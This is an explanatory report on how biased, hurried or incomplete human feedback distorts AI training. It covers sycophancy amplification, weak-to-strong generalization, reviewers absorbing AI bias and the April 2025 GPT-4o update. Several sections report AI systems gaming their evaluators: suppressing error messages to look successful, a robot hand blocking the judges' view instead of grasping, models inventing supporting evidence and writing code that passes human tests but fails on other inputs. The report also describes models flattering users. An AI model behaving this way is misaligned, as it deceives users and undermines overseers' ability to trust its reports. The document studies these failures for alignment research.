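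Asking reviewers to explain their verdicts may not expose wrong labels. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify their choice. In 200 trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. The swaps were deliberate, so the figure doesn't show how often real labels are wrong.

### Corrections used as labels

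A person who takes over from a robot or rewrites an agent's reply indicates both that something was wrong and what to do instead. They can be right about the problem but still choose a bad remedy. *RLIF* (2023) points out that an expert may recognize that a robot is choosing poor actions without being able to do the task well. Similarly, a manager may notice that a reply will anger a customer, but promise the wrong refund when rewriting it.

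*Q-OIL* (2026) measured the quality of such corrections. Eight people who knew how to operate robots by remote control supervised a simulated one on three tasks and took over when it was failing or making too little progress. They tended to step in when progress had stalled, so the timing of their interventions was informative. But their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, judged by how well the task could still go afterwards. A robot trained to copy every correction would often have learned actions no better than its own.

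According to *OopsieRecover* (2026), existing methods generally add corrections to the examples that the robot should copy. Some alternatives are more cautious. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that corrections vary in quality. *RLIF* learns from the fact that a person intervened rather than from the correction itself. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each action and how consistent the correction would be. It keeps the robot's actions close to the human's where corrections agree and gives the robot more freedom where they vary.

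*BEE*'s approach should reduce the effect of random error, but consistent corrections can still be wrong. If every supervisor grips a fragile part too tightly, their corrections will agree, and the robot will follow those mistaken corrections most closely.

### Silence counted as approval

In Anthropic's study of approvals, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The study did not examine training, but suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch a certain kind of error at the same rate and the developer treats everything they let pass as acceptable. Then 86.4% of the examples of that error would be labeled acceptable, and a model that learned to give the most common verdict would approve the error every time.

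These labels still contain some information if reviewers refuse harmless actions less often than dangerous ones. Suppose the same reviewers refuse 1% of harmless commands. A model trained to predict the probability of refusal would then predict 13.6% for dangerous commands and 1% for harmless ones, and the developer could block anything above 5%. But if supervisor bias makes reviewers refuse a certain error no more often than they refuse harmless actions, no threshold will block that error without also blocking harmless actions.

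The value of silence as evidence depends on who is silent. By Bayes' rule, when a reviewer with sensitivity s and specificity c reads a decision and does not object, the odds that it is harmful are multiplied by:

(1 − s)/c

When a reviewer stays silent on 99% of harmless decisions (c = 0.99) and catches 90% of harmful ones, silence cuts the odds that a decision is harmful to about a tenth of what they were. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful decisions, silence cuts the odds by just 13%. Silence doesn't change the odds when nobody has read the decision.

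Counting unreviewed decisions as approved makes the labels far worse. In the running example with s = 0.5, the system makes 1,000 harmful decisions every ten days, and the team catches one. If the developer counted the rest as approved, 99.9% of the harmful decisions would enter training as good examples. If the developer used only the decisions that someone had read, 50% of the harmful ones would be labeled as good. The log therefore has to record which decisions people read.

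*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) makes better use of silence with a method that models when a person would intervene and learns from both interventions and their absence. The method needed only a handful of interventions to train a robot. Learning from silence in this way is reasonable when an attentive person watches the robot throughout, but a developer who applied the method to a tired reviewer would also have to model how often that reviewer misses a problem. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes another method, Sirius, which weights data from a robot's use by an estimate of how much the person trusted the robot at the time.

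### Feedback that depends on the system's current behaviour

Many training methods assume that people's judgment of an action doesn't depend on how the system usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

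The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved that way on its first two attempts. On the third attempt, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The average rating of its first step was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant.

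MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a in situation s and behaving as usual afterwards, and V(s) is the expected value of behaving as usual from the start. For example, if a system's usual replies are worth 2 points, a reply worth 5 has an advantage of 3. Once the usual replies are worth 8, the same reply has an advantage of −3, although the reviewer's standards have not changed.

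If reviewers compare a decision with the system's usual behaviour, a developer who pools a year of verdicts on several versions may train the system on contradictory labels. Old praise for a mediocre reply could make a better version worse. Recording the version with each verdict would at least let the developer give old verdicts less weight. Such reviewers may also stop objecting to a fault once it has become normal.

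Feedback also fades as behaviour improves, since the advantage of a good action approaches zero once the system usually takes it. A system can unlearn what it was taught if its training method treats weaker praise as a lower rating of the behaviour. Researchers using an older method called TAMER gave a robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball. When they later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove forward, because the smaller reward lowered the method's estimate of the value of doing so.

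COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any reward strengthens the behaviour and silence changes nothing. A robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. One of the researchers gave the feedback, so people who don't know how the method works may have less success.

### Judgments based on incomplete records

Feedback can also be wrong because the record omits something important. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people who judged it saw only flat images, so they could not tell whether the hand had reached the object or was only in their line of sight to it. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object.

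*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software, and people judge it from a log. The assistant can install the software normally, in which case a failure leaves an error message, or suppress error messages. When the log shows neither success nor an error, people don't know whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried.

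In this invented example, reviewers think a log with no message is equally likely to mean a hidden failure, worth −6, or no attempt, worth 0, so they value the log at −3.

| Result | True value | Value to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | 6 |
| Failure with visible error | −5 | −5 |
| Failure with hidden error | −6 | −3 |

If half of all installations fail, installing normally is worth 0.5 on average, and reviewers value it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth 0 but seems to reviewers to be worth 1.5, so training on their judgments reinforces it. Suppression would stop looking better only if reviewers believed that more than 83% of the resulting logs concealed a failure.

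Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better because it leads people to overestimate its results more than they would under the best possible behaviour. They also define overjustification, in which the system produces worse results to stop people underestimating it. For example, to prove that an installation succeeded, an assistant may fill the log with details the user doesn't want.

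Lang and colleagues prove that a system trained to do what looks best to reviewers will show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if the same events always produce the same record and no behaviour both looks best and is best. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and people who choose between outcomes fairly rationally given their beliefs. It therefore shows what training favours but not how often deployed systems hide errors.

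A developer could try to account for what reviewers know and believe. In four small tests with simulated reviewers, standard training never produced the best behaviour, while a version that correctly modelled the reviewers' beliefs produced it three times, one of which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. Even a perfect model of reviewers' beliefs can be insufficient. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so a developer can't learn from reviewers' judgments of that log that people would object to the suppression.

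As an alternative to modelling reviewers' beliefs, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap judgments based on partial records with a few expensive ones based on complete records.

### How training amplifies agreement

A small bias in people's preferences can become a large one in the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this happens when a user states or implies a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each possible response y, let A(y) be 1 if y agrees with the false belief and 0 if y corrects it. Let r(y) be the reward model's score, and let β measure how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. The base model, which is the model before this training, gives response y with probability π₀(y).

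Training that maximises reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, ideally changes that probability to:

π₀(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of agreeing with the user then changes by:

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the base model's responses, so agreement increases if and only if agreeing responses have a higher average weight exp(βr) than correcting ones. When β is small, this means that agreeing responses have a higher average reward.

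The formula is easiest to follow if all agreeing responses have one score and all correcting responses have another. Write Δ for the first score minus the second, and p for the base model's probability of agreeing. After training, the probability is:

p × exp(βΔ) / [1 − p + p × exp(βΔ)]

If the base model agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 41% when βΔ = 0.5 and to 76% when βΔ = 2. If the reward instead favours correction (βΔ = −0.5), agreement falls to 21%. The absolute change is smaller when the base model rarely agrees. Starting from 1%, agreement reaches only 7% when βΔ = 2.

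The gap comes from people's preferences. In the model developers usually use to fit rewards, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0.5 means people choose the agreeing response in 62% of comparisons. With the same rater bias, agreement would be 41% at a training strength of β = 1 and 76% at β = 4.

Agreeing responses can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still receive a lower average reward, because reward depends on the average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each win 60% of these comparisons, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

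Rare, very high rewards can also reverse the effect as training becomes stronger. If agreeing responses always score 1, while a tenth of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0, weak training increases agreement because the average correction scores only 0.5. With stronger training, at β = 1, the few corrections that score 5 are favored so heavily that agreement falls.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. Their prompts were factual questions with either a misleading suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to correct the mistake. Three public reward models then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly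 30–40% of prompts.

The researchers then checked whether this gap predicted behaviour. A second model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the false belief increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

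This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure is less certain. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone or length. Shapira and colleagues did not control for this. They used small public reward models, while companies often use larger, private ones. For most prompts, the reward favoured correction.

The theory does not explain why raters would favour agreement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If they are right, a company that trains on its users' ratings risks more sycophancy than one that hires independent reviewers.

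### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would stop agreement from increasing. For prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response. Write m₁ for the base model's average of exp(βr) over agreeing responses and m₀ for the same average over corrections. The penalty is:

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

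In the simple case above, λ equals the reward gap Δ. Subtracting this penalty brings agreement back from 41% or 76% to the original 30%, but doesn't remove the sycophancy the base model already had.

To penalise a model for agreeing with false beliefs, the developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which prompts contain a false belief. Penalising agreement on every prompt would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Detecting agreement is difficult because a response can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector fails to detect.

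Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement score from the reward. It is not yet known whether Shapira and colleagues' more precise penalty would preserve more of the useful effects of training.

### Rater strain as a possible source of bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests another way raters might come to share a bias. People who judge distressing material for long periods may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little is known about the people who compare responses for RLHF.

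If strain affects a share f of the labels and changes the probability of preferring the comforting response by δ on those labels, the overall probability changes by fδ. Nobody has measured f or δ in practice, but one of the paper's illustrations uses f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, so a preference of 50% becomes 53%. This adds 0.12 to the reward gap. By the formula above, with β = 4, that would raise the share of comforting responses from 30% to about 41%.

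Shared working conditions would also make estimates of people's preferences less precise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This correlation does not cause the bias, since averaging would not remove a lean of three percentage points even if every rater worked alone.

A company could test the hypothesis by checking whether individual raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material. It would have to rule out other causes, such as changes in the mix of prompts, the instructions or the model under review. Outsiders can't run this test because it requires private records of what each rater saw. They can compare how finished models respond to distressed users and to neutral questions, but a difference wouldn't confirm the hypothesis, because a company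 may have made its model comforting on purpose.

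## Whether supervisor bias persists, fades or grows

Reviewers' bias in the training data can have four outcomes. Suppose the people who check refund claims are too ready to accept well-written ones. A system trained on their verdicts may copy the bias and approve the same bad claims. It may correct the bias, if it learned enough about fraud from other sources to disagree with the reviewers. It may amplify the bias and approve claims that even they would have refused. Or it may pass the bias on to new reviewers, who come to accept well-written claims after seeing the system do so. A system can correct one of its reviewers' biases while amplifying another.

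### When a system corrects its supervisor

The best-known experiments on correction date from 2023 and used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, errors included. They measured correction by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

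(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's errors would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 language-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. On predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%. That task is the closest to fitting a reward model to reviewers' verdicts, so the language-classification results probably overstate how much students would recover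 when trained on human feedback.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because they had trained every student to reproduce the labels, and a larger model has more capacity to do so. Initial tests with artificial errors suggested that students improve more on their supervisor when its errors are harder to imitate.

Burns and colleagues also encouraged correction by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student's predictions being better than the labels. If a model had already absorbed the reviewers' bias from internet text, rewarding its confidence would presumably entrench that bias.

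More labels from the same supervisor can undo some of the correction. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, because it had begun to fit the supervisor's errors. In theory, with unlimited data, this kind of training should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly. If a company keeps collecting verdicts from the same biased team, its system may therefore come to follow the team's bias more closely.

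*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically how a student can outperform its teacher. In the simplest model, the teacher has fitted the noise in its own training data too closely, and the student smooths some of it out. The student can't do better than the teacher if the teacher's training already smoothed out enough noise or too much. This mechanism is therefore unlikely to correct a consistent bias.

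A student can also outperform its teacher because its structure suits the task better, or because it knows something the teacher can't learn. In the refund example, the reviewers' verdicts might teach the system the company's rules, while its earlier training supplied knowledge of forged receipts. The proofs cover linear models and simple two-layer networks, so they show how correction can happen but not how often it does.

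### Why small models may be poor stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may overstate how well large models correct their supervisors' errors. First, large language models learn to predict text that people wrote, but they aren't trained to predict smaller models' mistakes. A human bias may therefore be much easier for them to copy than a small model's error. Second, the large models had probably seen human answers to similar questions before the experiment, which made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. The researchers suggest checking the results by having primary-school children supervise the strongest models.

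The biases that reviewers share are probably also the easiest for a model to learn. "Prefer the longer answer" is a simple rule that fits thousands of labels, whereas mistakes from lapses of attention follow no pattern that a model could learn from the case itself. If so, training will tend to preserve the shared biases and correct the random errors, which averaging would have removed anyway.

Similarity between a system and its supervisor matters too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. The measure they started from is:

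(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence.

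One study repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models shrank the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explains much less of the gain than the first figure suggests.

The same experiment shows that a system that overrules its reviewers' mistakes may also overrule them when they know something it doesn't. Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each student model on correct answers, to see what it was capable of. On questions that this version got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 72% of the time. On questions that the supervisor got right and this version got wrong, that student was right 42% of the time.

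If an organisation uses a second model as the reviewer to avoid human bias, that model may not provide an independent check when both models are capable. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. These findings are correlations, and the tests measured similarity using multiple-choice questions.

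### How a small lean becomes a large one

Shapira and colleagues proved that training that maximises reward can amplify a preference for agreement. A system that only learns to predict people's labels can also amplify their bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 judgments classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

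The researchers then trained the network on artificial labels with the same three-point lean but different amounts of random error.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct apart from a small lean | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgments | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random apart from a small lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

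In the last row, the network called every set sad. The labels contained no information about any particular set of faces, so the best way to predict them was to always give the slightly more common answer. Random error cancels when an organisation averages many labels, but it can magnify a bias when the system has to choose one verdict per case. Reporting a 53% probability instead of a verdict would avoid this. More careful labelling would too, even if it removed only the random errors and left the bias unchanged.

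People did not amplify the bias in the same way. When another group studied the first group's judgments and then judged new sets alone, they answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from 53%.

### Reviewers who catch less after training

A system can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the people who judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, now several generations old. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. People judged the outputs before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

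For question answering, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of the same kind of task and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

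| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People judged the answers less accurately than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three settings, but the outputs hardly became more correct. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed people's tests but failed on other inputs.

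The share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward. If the same happened with a deployed system that kept making as many errors, reviewers would flag about 41% fewer of them. An organisation that estimated the error rate from the reviewers' old sensitivity would wrongly conclude that training had reduced errors. To avoid this, it would have to remeasure sensitivity after each round of training, using the new system's own errors, because errors planted from an older version would be easier to spot.

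These results come from evaluators with little time, and from training that pushed a model towards a fixed and imperfect reward. We can't tell from them how large the effect is in current commercial systems. The programming result comes from training that rewarded a shallow check resembling human review, rather than human verdicts. Still, none of the rewards was designed to produce misleading answers. A method of reading a model's internal activity had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at detecting these errors.

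### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened to a deployed system in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

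According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes. Its explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who judge the answers to their own prompts.

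OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. A test can reveal a bias only if the people or measures used in it don't share that bias, so if users' ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, a trial that asked whether users liked the result was bound to make the change look like an improvement.

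OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within two days of the full release and removed it by restoring an earlier model, which took about another day. Restoring a model is much faster than retraining on better labels, but it worked only because the bias was new and an earlier version without it was available. A bias present since the first version can't be removed this way. OpenAI later committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

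### Reviewers who acquire the system's bias

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether the network's bias would spread to new people. These participants first judged sets of faces without the network and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, each time answering before they saw the network's answer. In this stage they answered "more sad" 56% of the time on average, and 61% in the last block. Because they answered first, the increase shows a change in how they judged faces rather than copying of the network's answer on each set.

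The label on the advice mattered as well as its content. When the network's answer differed from theirs, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it came from an AI, but 17% of the time if the researchers had told them it came from another person. Participants who saw other people's answers but believed they came from an AI changed theirs 32% of the time.

In another task, participants estimated what share of a field of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that exaggerated the share made their own estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. An organisation therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they have acquired a system's bias. Because accurate advice improved participants' own estimates, working with a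 good system can also train reviewers.

These experiments measured people's judgments while they were still using the AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) examined their judgments after the assistance stopped. Participants classified simulated tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong on one type, in which the less common colour made up 40% of the cells.

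In the second of their three experiments, participants with the AI's help misclassified 35% of the affected samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the AI was removed, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. The first group also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's error. In the third experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

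Noticing the errors did not protect everyone, since 58% of the assisted participants in the second experiment said they had detected mistakes in the advice. Practice without the AI did not protect everyone either. In the third experiment, another group began alone and misclassified 7% of the affected samples, but 37% once the AI began to advise them.

The participants were students and online volunteers who had just learned an invented task, and they were tested without the AI immediately afterwards. Experienced reviewers may be less affected, and the effect may disappear by the next day. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The clinicians seemed to have guessed the model's criteria and unintentionally adopted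 them. As its title indicates, the paper also reports that warnings about AI error reduce the bias people acquire.

New reviewers hired to correct a bias may acquire it themselves if they see the old system's verdicts while they learn the job. Training them first on cases with known answers and no AI advice seems sensible, but Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that it may not be enough.

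### How long a bias outlasts its source

Even if new reviewers have no bias at all, the system keeps some of what it learned from the old ones. In a simple model, the system holds a single estimate, such as the probability that a reviewer would approve a well-written claim, and each new label moves the estimate 1% of the way towards that label. After n unbiased labels, the average share of the original bias that remains is:

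0.99ⁿ

Half of the bias remains after 69 reviews, and a tenth after about 229. These figures count only reviews that are relevant to the bias. A verdict on a delivery date, for example, does nothing to correct a bias about refunds. The table gives the calculated time until half of the bias remains, at 200 reviews a day as in the running example and at one review a day as in Christiano's example of the counterfactual loop.

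| Reviews a day | Share of reviews that bear on the bias | Time until half remains |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 8 hours |
| 200 | 1% | 35 days |
| 200 | 0.1% | 345 days |
| 1 | 100% | 69 days |
| 1 | 1% | 19 years |

The harm done in the meantime depends on coverage. At 0.2% coverage, the system makes 500 relevant decisions for each one that a person reviews. If the bias initially causes errors in 10% of relevant decisions, it will cause about 500 × 100 × 0.1 = 5,000 errors before it fades completely. This total is the same whether relevant decisions are common or rare.

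Larger updates would remove the bias sooner but make the estimate less stable. If each label moved the estimate 10% of the way toward that label's value, half the bias would be gone after seven reviews. But if labels were evenly split between approval and refusal, the estimate would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for updates of 1%.

In this model, bias fades more slowly if reviewers absorb some of it from the system. If they absorb a share k, each review removes 1% × (1 − k) of the remaining bias, so the bias would never fade if k were 1. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the network's bias was about 15 points and participants shifted by about 6, so k was roughly 0.42. Half of the bias would then remain after 119 reviews instead of 69. Using the shift in the last block, k would be about 0.75 and half would remain after 277 reviews.

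If training multiplies the bias in the labels by g, the bias grows instead of fading whenever gk is greater than 1. The network in the faces experiment magnified the bias about fivefold, which gives gk ≈ 2. This is only an illustration, because the experiment covered one round, and nobody trained a second network on the judgments of the people who had absorbed the bias. The moving-dots task gave a much smaller k, about 0.1 to 0.2.

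Unlike this model, a neural network doesn't hold a separate estimate for each bias, so one correction may change its behaviour in many similar cases or in none. Developers also usually train on batches of labels, and many keep the old ones. If a company refits its reward model to all its labels, old and new, it will need 10,000 unbiased labels to halve the bias from 10,000 biased ones, rather than 69. Deleting or down-weighting the old labels would help more than waiting, if the company recorded who gave them.

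The calculation also assumes that the source of the bias is gone. If a quarter of the new labels still carry the old bias, the system's bias will settle at a quarter of its original size, however many reviews follow. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly show in theory that training under a persistent bias settles at the wrong point. They also fine-tuned a language model on mathematics problems, a subset of which had wrong answers. The model's accuracy on that subset declined, even though the training error fell and levelled off as it does in successful training.

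In two further experiments, data aimed at a known error corrected it better than the same amount of general data. In the refund example, a company that suspected a bias towards well-written claims could choose 20 of its 200 daily reviews from such claims, and the model's half-life would be three and a half days. In the experiments, though, the researchers had introduced the biases themselves and knew the right answers. A company has to suspect a bias before it can aim reviews at it, and the reviewers must not share that bias.

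### Whether longer deliberation removes bias

Christiano argues that reviewing fewer decisions leaves time to review each one more carefully, but this improves the system only to the extent that the extra care improves the reviewer's judgments. If a reviewer still finds polished prose convincing after an hour's thought, a system that perfectly predicts the reviewer's judgments will reproduce that preference in every decision.

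Suppose a hurried reviewer is wrong in 20% of cases, 12% through random slips and 8% through bias. A predictor trained on enough hurried labels can average out the slips, so its error rate may be close to 8%. If an hour of deliberation removed every slip but none of the bias, the predictor's error rate would still be about 8%. With plentiful labels, deliberation therefore has a lasting benefit only if it reduces bias, which is harder than avoiding slips.

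Deliberation helps more when labels are scarce, as they are in the counterfactual loop, because there are too few labels to average out the slips. Careful labels could also prevent the kind of magnification that Glickman and Sharot found with noisy labels, even if they did not reduce the bias itself.

The evidence that more time reduces bias is mixed. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can find them with enough time. But the task-specific reward model was also trained on judgments made without a time limit, and using it to train the language model raised evaluators' error rate by 16 points, compared with 7 for the general reward model. The cause may have been the reward model's poor predictions of those judgments rather than the judgments themselves. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more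 confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

How reviewers spend their time probably matters more than how much of it they have. Rereading a persuasive refund claim for an hour may only strengthen the first impression, while a ten-minute call to the shop could show that the receipt is forged. A reviewer who hasn't seen the system's prediction, or a second reviewer with a different background, also offers a perspective that the first reviewer wouldn't gain from an extra hour.

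Longer reviews also slow the correction of a bias that the system already has. Suppose the team in the running example replaced its 200 daily reviews with 10 that each took twenty times as long, and that this halved the bias in the labels, from 8% of relevant cases to 4%. If 1% of reviews bear on the bias, the team would collect only about 37 relevant labels in a year. By then, according to the simple model above, the system's bias would have fallen from 8% to 6.8%, and it would take nearly two years to reach 6%. The team could speed this up by choosing more of its ten daily cases from the area where it suspects the bias, or by giving each careful label more weight in training. Extra weight is safer for careful labels than for hurried ones because careful labels contain less random error.
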